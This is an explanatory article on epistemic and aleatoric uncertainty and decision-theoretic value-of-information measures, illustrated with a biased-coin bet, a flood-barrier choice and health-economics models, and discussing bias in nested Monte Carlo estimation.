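# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty and the expected value of perfect information

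## The two kinds of uncertainty and what it is worth to remove them

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty, which engineers usually call "aleatory", is uncertainty that an analyst treats as chance and that no available study can remove before the decision. Most practical decisions involve both. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) uses a levee as an example. The highest water level the levee will face is a matter of chance, while the level it can withstand is a fact that nobody knows exactly. Uncertainty about the parameters of the water level's probability distribution is also epistemic, because analysts have to estimate them from limited data.

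In decision theory, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the gain a decision-maker would expect from learning every uncertain quantity, including chance outcomes, before choosing. Research cannot deliver all of that gain, because a survey may reveal how strong a levee is but not which storms will come in the next fifty years. Someone deciding whether to act now or pay for more data first therefore needs a narrower figure, the expected gain from removing only the epistemic uncertainty. Straub and colleagues call this the expected value of the perfect model (EVPM), and no research programme can be worth more.

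### Where the ideas come from

The two kinds of uncertainty go back to two old meanings of the word "probability". The philosopher Hacking (2006) dates the modern concept to about 1660 and describes it as "essentially dual" from the start: it concerned both degrees of belief and devices, such as dice, that tend to produce stable long-run frequencies. The chapter *Duality* (2006) reports that Christiaan Huygens published the first textbook of probability in 1657, with expectation as its central concept. At about the same time, Blaise Pascal applied probabilistic reasoning to belief in God, which Hacking counts as the invention of decision theory.

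Hacking calls the two sides "aleatoric", from the Latin for dice, and "epistemological". Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability*, a page from a Cambridge programme on the public understanding of risk, explains them with a die. Before the throw, nobody can know the result. After the throw, with the die under a cover, the result exists but the onlookers don't know it. The probability of a six is one in six both times, and the mathematics is the same. The difference still matters a lot to somebody about to bet, because after the throw they could pay to look under the cover.

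The die also shows that whether an uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on context, as the survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) argues. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues against equating epistemic uncertainty with the uncertainty that data can reduce. This dispute has limited consequences for pricing research. If no data could ever settle some epistemic quantity, the expected value of perfect information overstates the value research can achieve, but it is still an upper bound.

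The measures are much younger than the distinction. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 2000), a reprint of a 1961 book, set out to make the theory of utility and subjective probability usable in the economic analysis of sampling. *Value of Information* (Jackson, Presanis and colleagues, 2017) credits that book with the first detailed account of the subject. *The Value of Information in War* credits Ronald Howard of Stanford University with inventing "information value theory" in 1966. In Howard's example, a company about to bid for a contract has to work out how much to pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest competing bid. The lecture notes *Value of Information* (van Dorp and Mazzuchi, 2006) define the clairvoyant as an expert who is never wrong about whether an event will occur. A laboratory could measure only a die's bias, but such an expert could also predict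 how the die will land.

### A coin and a bet

A decision model is a list of options, a list of uncertain quantities with their probabilities, and the utility of each option under each value of those quantities. Utility is a number that expresses how much the decision-maker prefers one result to another. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the option's possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

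Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.8 or 0.3, and a bettor considers the two equally likely. A bet on one toss wins £100 on heads and loses £100 on tails. The bettor may also decline the bet, for a payoff of £0. Uncertainty about the coin's bias is epistemic, because enough tosses would reveal it. Uncertainty about the outcome of the toss is aleatoric, because the toss happens only after the bettor has chosen.

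With a bias of 0.8 the bet is worth 0.8 × £100 − 0.2 × £100 = £60 on average. With a bias of 0.3 it is worth 0.3 × £100 − 0.7 × £100 = −£40. The bettor does not know which coin is on the table, so the bet is worth

0.5 × £60 + 0.5 × (−£40) = £10.

This beats declining, and a bettor who has to choose now should bet.

The overall chance of heads, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, leads to the same £10. The right figure to bet on is 0.55, although neither of the two possible coins has that chance of heads. Understanding Uncertainty retells a similar example from the mathematician Laplace, in which someone knows that a coin is biased but not in which direction. A half is then the sensible degree of belief in heads, even though the coin's own chance of heads is certainly not a half.

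Measuring utility in pounds assumes that the bettor is risk-neutral. If they would mind losing £100 more than they would enjoy winning it, the information is worth the largest fee they could pay without making their expected utility lower than it would be without the information. Finding that fee requires searching over possible fees instead of subtracting one expected value from another.

### The measures in one notation

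Let a stand for an option, θ (theta) for all the epistemic quantities together, y for the chance outcomes, and u(a, θ, y) for the utility. E[ ] is the average over whatever is still unknown, a vertical bar means "given", and maxₐ is the highest value that any option reaches. A decision-maker who chooses now can expect

V₀ = maxₐ E[ u(a, θ, y) ].

Every measure of the value of information compares this with the expected utility of choosing later, after learning something. For the EVPI, the decision-maker learns everything:

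EVPI = E[ maxₐ u(a, θ, y) ] − V₀.

For the EVPM, the decision-maker learns θ and still has to choose before y happens:

EVPM = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, θ, y) | θ ] ] − V₀.

The two formulas differ in where the choice comes. In the EVPI the decision-maker picks a fresh option for each combination of θ and y. In the EVPM one option has to serve for all the chance outcomes that a given θ allows, so the average over chance goes inside the maximum; the average over θ stays outside, because nobody knows in advance what the research will find. (Analysts who estimate the EVPM by simulation often copy this structure, with an outer loop for θ and an inner loop for y.)

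Research seldom covers every unknown. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the gain from learning one epistemic quantity, or one group of them, exactly. With φ (phi) for that quantity or group,

EVPPI(φ) = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, θ, y) | φ ] ] − V₀.

Nor does a real study reveal anything exactly. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the gain from a particular study of a particular size, before its cost. If z stands for the data that the study will produce,

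EVSI(z) = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, θ, y) | z ] ] − V₀.

The inner average now uses the posterior, the probabilities that the decision-maker will hold after seeing the data, in place of the prior, the probabilities held before. Since the data do not exist yet, the outer average runs over all the results that the study might have. The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) then brings in the number of people whom the decision affects, N, and the cost of the study, C:

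ENBS(z) = N × EVSI(z) − C(z).

Researchers in some fields, including Jackson and colleagues, write the same measures with losses instead of utilities and minimize expected loss, which gives identical results. None of the gains can be negative for a decision-maker of this kind, because they can ignore the information and choose as before. When a study bears only on φ, its EVSI cannot exceed EVPPI(φ), which cannot exceed the EVPM, which cannot exceed the EVPI.

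### The measures for the coin

A clairvoyant bettor, who knows how the toss will fall, bets if it will be heads and declines if it will be tails. The overall chance of heads is 0.55, so the expected gain is 0.55 × £100 + 0.45 × £0 = £55. Choosing now, without that knowledge, has an expected value of £10, so the EVPI is £55 − £10 = £45.

Suppose that a perfect laboratory reports the bias but not the outcome of the toss. If the report is 0.8, the bettor bets and expects £60. If it is 0.3, the bettor declines and gets nothing. Before the report arrives, the bettor expects 0.5 × £60 + 0.5 × £0 = £30, so the EVPM is £20.

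The £20 comes entirely from the case in which the coin has bias 0.3. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) point out in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* that information has value only if it changes the decision. They compute the expected value of perfect information by averaging an "opportunity benefit", the difference in payoff between the best choice given the truth and the choice the decision-maker would have made anyway. If the bias is 0.8, this benefit is zero, because the bettor was going to bet anyway. If the bias is 0.3, it is £40, the expected loss that the bettor now avoids. The two biases are equally likely, so the average benefit is £20.

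With only one epistemic quantity in the model, the EVPPI of the bias is also £20. The measure becomes useful when there is a second unknown. Suppose that the prize for heads is £80 or £120, equally likely and unrelated to the bias, and that the bookmaker knows which. The bet is still worth £10 on average, and knowing the bias is still worth £20. If a bettor learns only the prize, the bet is worth −£1 when the prize is £80, so the bettor declines it, and £21 when the prize is £120. The average of £0 and £21 is £10.50, which is 50 pence more than the original £10, so the prize has an EVPPI of 50 pence. Knowing both is worth £20, the same as knowing the bias alone, because once the bettor knows the bias, learning the prize would not change the choice.

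The value of several pieces of information together is therefore not the sum of their separate values. Straub and colleagues note that it can be smaller, as here, or larger. It is larger if, for example, two fair coins have been tossed and hidden under separate cups, and you are offered a bet that wins £100 if they match and loses £100 if they differ. Looking under only one cup is worth nothing, because the chance of a match stays at one half, but looking under both is worth £50.

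Perfect laboratories are rare, and the bettor in the original example is more likely to get a trial toss. Bayes' rule gives the posterior. Heads comes up with chance 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 by way of the coin with bias 0.8, and with chance 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 by way of the other. After a trial toss that lands heads, the probability of a bias of 0.8 is therefore 0.4 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.727, and the bet is worth 0.727 × £60 − 0.273 × £40 = £32.73. After tails, the probability of a bias of 0.8 falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.222. The bet is then worth 0.222 × £60 − 0.778 × £40 = −£17.78, and the bettor declines. Before the trial toss, the whole plan is worth

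0.55 × £32.73 + 0.45 × £0 = £18.

Subtracting the £10 leaves an EVSI of £8. The EVSI rises with more trial tosses and approaches the EVPM. With ten tosses, the bettor should bet after six or more heads. The probability of that is 0.967 with the coin of bias 0.8 and 0.047 with the other, which gives an EVSI of about £18.07.

If the trial toss costs £5, its ENBS for a single bettor is £3. If a thousand people face the same bet on the same coin and all see the result, the EVSI is £8,000 in total, so a trial costing £3,000 would still have an ENBS of £5,000. In practice the number of people is uncertain, and the 2021 guide by Jackson and colleagues advises analysts to check how much their results depend on it.

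### Two uses of the name "EVPI"

Readers who move between fields need to watch the names. Health economists usually write "EVPI" for the quantity that Straub and colleagues call the EVPM. The guide by Jackson and colleagues, for example, defines EVPI as the expected value of learning all the parameters of a model. The formula looks like the one for the EVPI above:

E[ maxₐ NB(a, θ) ] − maxₐ E[ NB(a, θ) ].

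Net benefit (NB) is the health that a policy brings to the average member of a population, minus its cost on the same scale. Chance differences between individual patients are therefore averaged out before the expected value of perfect information is calculated. *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size* likens perfect information to the result of an unbiased randomised trial of infinite size. Such a trial would show how well a treatment works on average, but not which patients will recover.

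Straub and colleagues explain why both usages are consistent. If an analyst averages the utility over chance before calculating the value of perfect information, the EVPI equals the EVPM. If the model keeps the chance outcomes as inputs, the EVPI also includes the value of knowing those outcomes in advance, which no study can reveal. Straub and colleagues recommend reporting the EVPM because the larger figure can mislead. For the coin, a health economist would report an "EVPI" of £20, and an engineer who had kept the toss in the model would report £45. Neither has made an error, but only the £20 should be compared with the price of a study.

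### Variance and value

Scientists more often describe uncertainty by its variance than by its price, and variance also has an epistemic and an aleatoric part. Give the toss the value 1 for heads and 0 for tails. With an overall chance of heads of 0.55, the variance of this indicator is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. For a bettor who knew the bias, it would be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 with one coin and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 with the other. The average of these, 0.185, is the variance that would on average remain after someone learned the bias, so it is aleatoric. The remaining 0.0625 is epistemic. It equals the variance of the bias itself: 0.8 and 0.3 each lie 0.25 away from 0.55, and 0.25² = 0.0625. The general rule, the law of total variance, is

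Var(y) = Var( E[ y | θ ] ) + E[ Var( y | θ ) ],

with the epistemic part first.

By this measure, a quarter of the uncertainty is epistemic. In the bettor's money the proportion is higher, at £20 out of £45, or 44 per cent. The other £25 comes from chance. A bettor who knows the bias is 0.8 will bet, and on two tosses in ten will lose £100 that a clairvoyant would have kept. A bettor who knows it is 0.3 will decline, missing £100 that a clairvoyant would have won on three tosses in ten. These shortfalls average £20 and £30 per toss, and the mean of the two is £25.

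The two proportions differ because they correspond to different decisions. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), a critique of how machine-learning researchers use the two terms, proposes starting with the decision and its loss, and measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action under present beliefs. The reducible part is the loss that the decision-maker expects unlimited new data to remove. On this view, variance is the correct measure when the task is to predict a number and the penalty is the squared error. Other penalties yield other measures, including entropy. A forecaster predicting this coin under squared error should name 0.55 and expect a penalty of 0.2475. If the forecaster knew the bias, they would name that instead, and the expected penalty would fall to 0.185. The difference, 0.0625, is both the epistemic variance and the forecaster's EVPM.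 Straub and colleagues, working in engineering, likewise conclude that an input's share of the variance is a suitable measure of its importance when utility falls with the square of an error, but may be a poor one otherwise.

Suppose the possible biases are 0.8 and 0.6 instead of 0.8 and 0.3. The bet is then worth £60 with one coin and £20 with the other. The bettor would take it now and would still take it after learning either bias, so learning the bias would not change the decision.

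| | Bias 0.8 or 0.3 | Bias 0.8 or 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of choosing now | £10 | £40 |
| One trial toss (EVSI) | £8 | £0 |
| The bias (EVPM) | £20 | £0 |
| The toss itself (EVPI) | £45 | £30 |
| Variance of the heads indicator | 0.2475 | 0.21 |
| Epistemic part | 0.0625 | 0.01 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.185 | 0.20 |

The second pair of biases still leaves some epistemic variance, which a study could remove. The forecaster would pay a little for that study, but it is worth nothing to the bettor, who would bet whatever it found. The EVPI of £30 would be quite misleading here, because all of it comes from knowing the result of the toss in advance.

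In models of real policies, the value of better data also depends on the decision as well as the uncertainty. The guide by Jackson and colleagues uses a deliberately simple model of a city that is considering halving the air pollution from its transport. The model predicts about 375 fewer strokes a year, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 120 to 800. Suppose the authority will adopt the policy only if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year, a threshold that represents the policy's costs. On present evidence it should keep things as they are, but better data would be valuable because the true figure may well be above 500. If the threshold were 100, the whole interval would be above it, so the authority would adopt the policy at once and gain almost nothing from further measurement, even though its estimate would be just as uncertain.

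*Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* lists three conditions that tend to make a parameter worth learning: a wide spread in its possible values, a strong influence on the net benefit, and real doubt about which option is best. Variance reflects only the first two. If there is no doubt about which option is best, learning the parameter has no value, even when the spread and influence are large.

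### When a study can pay

These measures lead to a stopping rule. A study that costs more than the EVPM is not worth running, however well it is designed. If it costs less, it is worth running only if its own EVSI exceeds its cost. Both figures have to cover everyone the decision affects before they are compared with the cost.

Suppose that a single bettor, again facing possible biases of 0.8 and 0.3, can buy a study of the coin for £25. The price is above the EVPM of £20, so the bettor should refuse whatever the study's design. Comparing the price with the EVPI of £45 would not have ruled the study out. At £12 the price is below the EVPM, so the decision depends on the design. A study of one trial toss has an EVSI of £8 and therefore loses £4 on average, while a study of ten tosses gains about £6.

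Guides to clinical research apply the rule in this order, using "EVPI" in the health economists' sense. *Expected Value of Sample Information to Guide the Design* treats further research as potentially worthwhile if it costs less than the EVPI, and only then considers the EVSI and the ENBS of particular designs. *Prioritisation and design of clinical trials* adds the EVPPI between these two steps, because one trial is unlikely to measure everything that matters to a decision. A cohort study, which follows a group of people over time, may be the right choice if most of the value lies in knowing how common a disease is, while a randomised trial may be better if it lies in knowing the effect of a treatment. The EVPPI also lowers the maximum worth spending on a narrow study. In the example with the uncertain prize, a bettor should pay no more than 50 pence for an inquiry into the prize alone,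 although the EVPM is forty times as high.

The ceiling depends on the probabilities in the model, and an analyst who leaves out a possibility will set it too low or too high. The coin with possible biases of 0.8 and 0.6 has an EVPM of zero. Suppose the bettor now assigns a probability of 0.1 to a bias of 0.3 and splits the rest equally between 0.8 and 0.6. Betting is still the best choice, with an expected value of 0.45 × £60 + 0.45 × £20 − 0.1 × £40 = £32. But in one case out of ten a study would save the bettor an expected £40, so the EVPM rises from zero to £4.

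## Choosing a flood barrier: the calculation with and without the randomness of floods

Real projects have many epistemic quantities, not just one as in the coin example. Straub and colleagues work through an invented choice between three protection systems, with five epistemic quantities and one aleatoric one. The example is still small enough to check parts of it by hand. Their paper does not specify the hazard, so here it is a flood and the systems are barriers.

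### The three barriers

Barriers 1, 2 and 3 cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. Each has a resistance, the highest water level it can withstand. The load is the highest level that the water will reach over the period that the planner cares about. If the load S stays below the resistance Rₐ of barrier a, there is no damage. Above that, damage grows in proportion to the excess:

damage = 0 if S < Rₐ,

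damage = C_F × (S − Rₐ) if S ≥ Rₐ.

C_F is the cost of failure for each unit of excess. Utility is minus the sum of the damage and the construction cost, so the planner wants the lowest expected total. The planner knows none of the other quantities exactly:

| Quantity | Kind | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load S | aleatoric | Gumbel | M + 0.58 | 1.28 |
| Location parameter M | epistemic | normal | 7.5 | 1 |
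| Resistance R₁ | epistemic | lognormal | 10 | 1 |
| Resistance R₂ | epistemic | lognormal | 12 | 1 |
| Resistance R₃ | epistemic | lognormal | 14 | 1 |
| Cost of failure C_F | epistemic | lognormal | €30 million | €10 million |

Engineers often use the Gumbel distribution for maxima, such as the highest flood in a century, because it has a long upper tail. Its location parameter M is the most likely value of the load S, and changing M shifts the whole distribution up or down. A hydrologist can estimate M from records because it describes the river's general behavior, but records don't contain S, the load that will occur in one particular future.

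With both kinds of uncertainty averaged out, the three barriers compare as follows, in millions of euros:

| | Construction cost | Expected damage | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 1 | 13 | 5.31 | 18.31 |
| Barrier 2 | 15 | 0.84 | 15.84 |
| Barrier 3 | 17 | 0.12 | 17.12 |

Barrier 2 has an expected utility of −15.84, against −18.31 for barrier 1 and −17.12 for barrier 3, so a planner who has to decide now should build it. Barrier 2 costs €2 million more than barrier 1 and reduces expected damage by €4.47 million. Barrier 3 costs another €2 million but reduces expected damage by only a further €0.72 million, because there is little damage left to prevent.

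### Two limits on the price of a survey

Suppose an engineering firm offers to survey the river and the barrier designs for €1.5 million. The planner can compare this price with the value of perfect information before asking what the survey would measure.

A clairvoyant planner, who knows everything including the load, would nearly always build the cheapest barrier that will hold. The exception is a flood that tops a barrier by a few hundredths of a unit, where the damage costs less than the next barrier up. Straub and colleagues put the EVPI at €2.3 million, so the clairvoyant's expected total is about €13.5 million, not much more than the price of barrier 1. The survey looks affordable by this test, since it costs €0.8 million less than the EVPI.

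However, no survey can reveal the future flood. At best, it could establish M, the three resistances and the cost of failure exactly, and the planner would still have to build before knowing S. The expected gain from this information is the EVPM, €0.92 million. The survey costs more than that, so even a flawless one would leave the planner €580,000 worse off on average than building barrier 2 at once.

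The two figures differ by €1.38 million, which is 60 per cent of the EVPI and comes entirely from knowing the outcome of a random event in advance. Any study priced between €0.92 million and €2.3 million would cost less than the EVPI but more than its expected benefit.

### What each unknown is worth

For each epistemic quantity, Straub and colleagues report the EVPPI and the probability that learning the quantity would change the choice of barrier:

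| Quantity | EVPPI | Share of the EVPM | Probability of a different choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance R₁ | €459,000 | 49.8% | 0.36 |
| Location parameter M | €336,000 | 36.5% | 0.37 |
| Resistance R₂ | €81,000 | 8.8% | 0.07 |
| Cost of failure C_F | €2,000 | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| Resistance R₃ | €0 | 0% | 0 |

The most valuable quantity to learn is R₁, the strength of barrier 1. The planner does not intend to build this barrier, but it is €2 million cheaper than barrier 2 and might be good enough. If its expected damage turned out to be below €2.84 million, its total would fall below €15.84 million and the planner should switch to it. That happens when R₁ is above about 10.3, which has a probability of a little over one third.

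For R₂, by contrast, only a lower value than expected could change the choice. Barrier 3 would become the better buy if barrier 2's expected damage exceeded €2.12 million, which would require R₂ to be below about 10.6. This is unlikely, because 10.6 is well under R₂'s mean of 12.

Learning R₃ alone has no value, because no result could change the decision. This can be shown without simulation. Even if barrier 3 could never fail, it would cost €17 million, which is more than the expected total cost of barrier 2. Any risk of failure would only add to the expected cost of barrier 3.

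The effect of the cost of failure, C_F, is also easy to check by hand, because the expected damage for all three barriers is proportional to it. Barrier 1 becomes the best choice only if C_F is below about €13 million, and barrier 3 only if it is above about €83 million. The lognormal distribution gives these two cases a combined probability of about 0.01. Barrier 2 is therefore almost certain to be the best choice, even though C_F is quite uncertain, with a standard deviation of a third of its mean.

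Learning M would change the decision about as often as learning R₁, but the EVPPI of R₁ is a third higher. Dividing each EVPPI by the probability of a changed decision gives an average saving of about €1.3 million for R₁ and €0.9 million for M when the decision changes. Straub and colleagues find the probability of a changed decision easier to explain to clients, but regard the EVPPI as the more relevant measure.

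Some of these results depend on having only three barriers to choose from. In another version of the example, Straub and colleagues let the designer choose any mean resistance, with construction cost rising by €1 million per unit. The best design then has a mean resistance of 11.9. The EVPM is similar, at €1.04 million, but the EVPPI of the cost of failure, C_F, rises from €2,000 to €61,000. Almost any information about C_F is now useful, because the designer can adjust the mean resistance in response to even a small difference from the expected cost, but with three barriers a moderate difference doesn't change the best choice.

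### Why the values do not add up

The five EVPPIs add up to €878,000, while learning all five quantities together is worth €920,000. The joint value is slightly higher here because some facts are useful only alongside others. For example, learning R₃, the strength of barrier 3, is worth nothing on its own. But if the planner also learned that M was about 9, one and a half units above its mean, barriers 2 and 3 would be almost equally good, and R₃ could determine which is better.

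The load also has an EVPPI. Straub and colleagues calculate it as €1.88 million but leave it out of their table because no one can buy this information. Adding it to the EVPM gives €2.80 million, more than the €2.3 million EVPI for the same six quantities, because information about the load partly substitutes for information about the epistemic quantities. For example, M matters only because it helps to predict S, so learning M is worth €336,000 on its own but nothing to a planner who already knows S.

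An analyst therefore cannot find the EVPM by subtracting the value of the load from the EVPI. The subtraction gives €0.42 million, less than half the correct figure, and an analyst who relied on it would reject studies that might be worth buying. Instead, the analyst has to calculate directly the value of learning, as a group, the quantities that a study would settle.

### Averaging out chance

To calculate the EVPM, the analyst first removes the load from the model by averaging over it. For given values of M, Rₐ and C_F, the expected damage behind barrier a is

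Dₐ(M, Rₐ, C_F) = ∫ C_F × (s − Rₐ) × f(s; M) ds, from s = Rₐ upwards,

where f(s; M) is the Gumbel density of the load. The result no longer contains S. It is still uncertain, because M, Rₐ and C_F are, but all the remaining uncertainty is epistemic. From here on the EVPI of the reduced model is the EVPM of the original one.

Structural engineers treat the probability of failure in the same way. In *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis*, Agrell and Dahl (2020) average over the random environment and treat the resulting probability of failure as uncertain for epistemic reasons. For barrier 1 with a resistance of exactly 10, the probability that the water tops it is about 3 per cent if M is 6.5, 8 per cent if M is 7.5 and 20 per cent if M is 8.5. Each percentage already accounts for the randomness of floods, and the analyst is unsure which one is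 right only because M is unknown.

Averaging the damage in this way is safe only if utility is linear in damage, so that every extra euro of damage counts the same. This holds for the planner here, whose utility is minus the total cost, but it might not hold for a small town. A 1 per cent chance of €100 million in damage has the same average as a certain €1 million, but the €100 million loss could bankrupt the town. If disutility grows with the square of the damage, the gamble is a hundred times as bad as the certain loss, yet an analyst who averaged the damage first would treat them as equal. In such cases Straub and colleagues have the analyst calculate the utility of every outcome first and then average the utilities over chance, which is always correct.

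### Outer and inner simulation

The barrier example allows a formula for the average over chance. Most models do not, and analysts then have to simulate. Brennan (2007), in *Calculating Partial Expected Value Of Perfect Information Via Monte-Carlo Sampling Algorithms*, explains why one pass of random sampling is not enough: the definition contains two averages with a maximum between them, so the analyst has to evaluate them separately. For the barriers, the steps are:

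1. Draw one value each for M, R₁, R₂, R₃ and C_F from their distributions. This is an outer draw.
2. Holding those values fixed, draw many loads from the Gumbel distribution with that M. These are the inner draws. Work out the damage behind each barrier for every load, and average it.
3. Add the construction costs and record the lowest of the three totals.
4. Repeat the first three steps thousands of times and average the recorded totals.
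5. Subtract this average from €15.84 million, the expected total for the barrier that the planner would build now. The result is an estimate of the EVPM.

Three possible outer draws illustrate the third step. For simplicity, only M varies between them, and the resistances and the cost of failure stay at their means. The totals, in millions of euros, come from the formula for expected damage, which gives the result that a very large number of inner draws would approach.

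| M | Barrier 1 | Barrier 2 | Barrier 3 | Best choice | Saving compared with barrier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 13.90 | 15.12 | 17.02 | Barrier 1 | 1.22 |
| 7.5 | 15.41 | 15.33 | 17.05 | Barrier 2 | 0 |
| 9.5 | 28.77 | 17.41 | 17.33 | Barrier 3 | 0.08 |

The EVPM is the average of the last column over all possible outer draws. In the middle row, where every epistemic quantity is at its mean, barriers 1 and 2 are almost equal, although barrier 2 is €2.47 million better in expectation. This is because unfavourable values add far more damage than favourable ones remove. With M at 9.5, barrier 1 has nearly €16 million of expected damage, while with M at 6.5 its expected damage is only about €1.5 million lower than in the middle row. A planner who ran the model once, on best estimates, would badly underestimate the risk of the cheap barrier.

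Small changes to the procedure give the other measures. For the EVPI, the analyst records the lowest total for each load instead of averaging over loads first. For the EVPPI of M, the outer loop draws only M, and the inner loop draws the load, the resistances and the cost of failure. If some inputs are correlated, the inner draws must reflect the correlation. For example, if all three barriers would stand on the same soil, a high R₁ should make a high R₂ more likely.

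Health economists use the same two-level design, with patients in place of floods. In *Intensive Case Finding and Isoniazid Preventative Therapy in HIV Infected Individuals*, Maheswaran and Barton (2012) compared nine strategies for screening people with HIV in sub-Saharan Africa for tuberculosis. They ran their model 10,000 times for each strategy, with 10,000 simulated individuals in each run. Between runs, they varied uncertain inputs such as how common tuberculosis is and how often a chest X-ray detects it. Each run included many individuals to account for chance, since two people with the same risks can have different outcomes.

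Averaging over individuals gave the expected costs and health effects of each strategy under one set of inputs. Removing all uncertainty about the inputs was worth about $2 million, summed over the people the decision would affect in five years, if a health service would pay $2,167 for a year of life in full health, and about $98 million if it would pay $6,500. Examining everyone's sputum under a microscope was the best strategy at both prices, but the probability that it was best fell from 0.96 at the lower price to 0.58 at the higher one. More than half of the $98 million came from learning how common active and latent tuberculosis are in the population.

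Maheswaran and Barton used one loop instead of two to calculate the values of separate groups of inputs, which saved computing time. They first checked that the inputs were not correlated with each other and that net benefit was a sum of products of inputs. When the inputs are independent and net benefit has this form, the average net benefit equals the net benefit at the average inputs, so the inner loop is unnecessary. The barriers do not meet the second condition, as the misleading middle row of the table shows. In the tuberculosis model, the values of the six groups add up to about $82 million at the higher price, less than the total of $98 million for all inputs together. At the lower price they add up to about $4 million, double the total. The shortcut could explain some of the mismatch, but in the barrier example, too, the separate values can add up to more or less than the total.

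### What goes wrong with too few inner draws

An analyst with a slow model may run only a few simulations in the inner loop to save time. The coin from the previous section, with a bias of 0.8 or 0.3, is simple enough that we can calculate the resulting error exactly. The true EVPM is £20. Suppose the analyst draws a bias, simulates only two tosses, averages the bet's payoff over them, and records the higher of that average and the £0 from declining.

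With the bias at 0.3, a bettor should decline. But if both simulated tosses are heads, which has probability 0.09, their average is £100, and the program records a £100 gain from a bet worth −£40. With the bias at 0.8, the bettor should bet and accept the losses. But if both tosses are tails, which has probability 0.04, the program records £0, as if the bettor had foreseen them. The average recorded value is therefore £64 instead of £60 for the coin with bias 0.8, and £9 instead of £0 for the coin with bias 0.3. The mean of the two recorded averages is £36.50. Subtracting the £10 expected from betting now gives an EVPM of £26.50, which is nearly a third too high.

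| Inner draws for each bias | Average estimate of the EVPM |
|---|---|
| 1 | £45.00 |
| 2 | £26.50 |
| 4 | £23.02 |
| 10 | £20.67 |
| No limit | £20.00 |

With a single inner draw, the estimate is £45, which is the EVPI. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multilevel and Quasi Monte Carlo Methods* that this holds in general. The program makes its choice after the result of the one toss is known, so it has the same information as a clairvoyant. In the barrier example, an analyst who drew only one load for each set of epistemic values would report €2.3 million as the EVPM and might well commission the €1.5 million survey.

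Oakley, Brennan and colleagues (2010) prove in *Simulation Sample Sizes for Monte Carlo Partial EVPI Calculations* that the average error in this part of the calculation can only be upward. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the highest of several noisy figures is at least as high as the highest of their averages. Extra outer draws do not remove this error. With two tosses for each, a million draws of the bias would still give an estimate very close to £26.50, which is too high.

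The estimate of the value of choosing now can also have this error. If the analyst estimated the £10 from two simulated tosses, the estimate would average £30.25. The formula subtracts this value, so the estimated EVPI would average £24.75 instead of £45. Goda (2016), in *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information*, notes that the two errors have opposite effects, so in principle the estimate of an EVPPI could be too high or too low. In practice, estimating the value of choosing now needs only one loop, so analysts can usually run enough simulations to estimate it well. The remaining error is the overstatement from the inner loop.

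Oakley and colleagues measured this upward bias in a model that compares two drugs and has nineteen uncertain inputs. They set the value of learning all the inputs to 100. On that scale, the true EVPPI of one input, the share of patients who respond to the first drug, was 15.1. With ten inner draws, the estimate was too high by 15.6, making it more than double the true value. The excess was 1.6 with 100 draws and 0.25 with 500.

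Their remedy is a pilot study of the model. The analyst picks 21 values of the input of interest, runs the model 30 times at each, and records the mean and spread of each option's net benefit. These 630 runs are enough to predict how far the maximum would overshoot with any larger number of inner draws, because the noise in an average shrinks at a known rate as the number of draws grows. In the drug model, the predictions closely matched the errors found by repeating the full calculation a thousand times.

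For a slow model, the pilot may show that the full calculation would take too long. Oakley and colleagues also tried a model of multiple sclerosis treatments that took about seven seconds per run. With 10,000 outer and 10,000 inner draws, calculating the EVPPI of one of its 128 uncertain inputs would have taken 22.2 years. They judged that an accurate answer would need at least about a million runs, or 81 days, so they turned to a faster statistical approximation of the model.

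Using two loops takes many runs because the analyst has to reduce two errors at once. According to Fang and colleagues, the number of runs is proportional to the inverse cube of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes eight times as many runs, compared with four times as many in ordinary simulation. If the overstatement halves whenever the number of inner draws doubles, Goda's analysis implies that the best way to divide a million runs is roughly 10,000 outer draws with 100 inner draws each. Earlier practical advice favoured more inner draws than outer ones.

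Goda and Fang and colleagues both use multilevel simulation, which reaches the same accuracy with less computation. It starts from the estimate with one inner draw, which takes little computation, and adds corrections for moving from one draw to two, from two to four, and so on. For the coin, the sum begins £45 − £18.50 − £3.49 − £1.99 and approaches £20. Each correction compares two calculations that share the same random draws, so it varies little and the analyst needs fewer outer draws to estimate it accurately. Goda's version chooses at random how many corrections to compute and weights them so that the final estimate is unbiased.

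### Regression on existing runs

Strong, Oakley and Brennan (2013), in *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information*, developed a regression method that doesn't need the inner loop. It is meant for analysts who have already run a model thousands of times to see how uncertain its results are, and it uses only those runs. If each run has to simulate 10,000 patients, 1,000 outer draws with 1,000 inner draws each would mean simulating ten billion patients, which most analysts would not attempt.

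It rests on one observation. Let φ be the quantity whose EVPPI the analyst wants. In any single run, the utility of option a is

u = gₐ(φ) + error,

where gₐ(φ) is the expected utility of that option for a given φ, and the error comes from everything else that varied in the run. The error averages zero. The inner loop exists only to find gₐ(φ), and an analyst can also find it by fitting a curve to the runs that are already there, as with any other noisy data.

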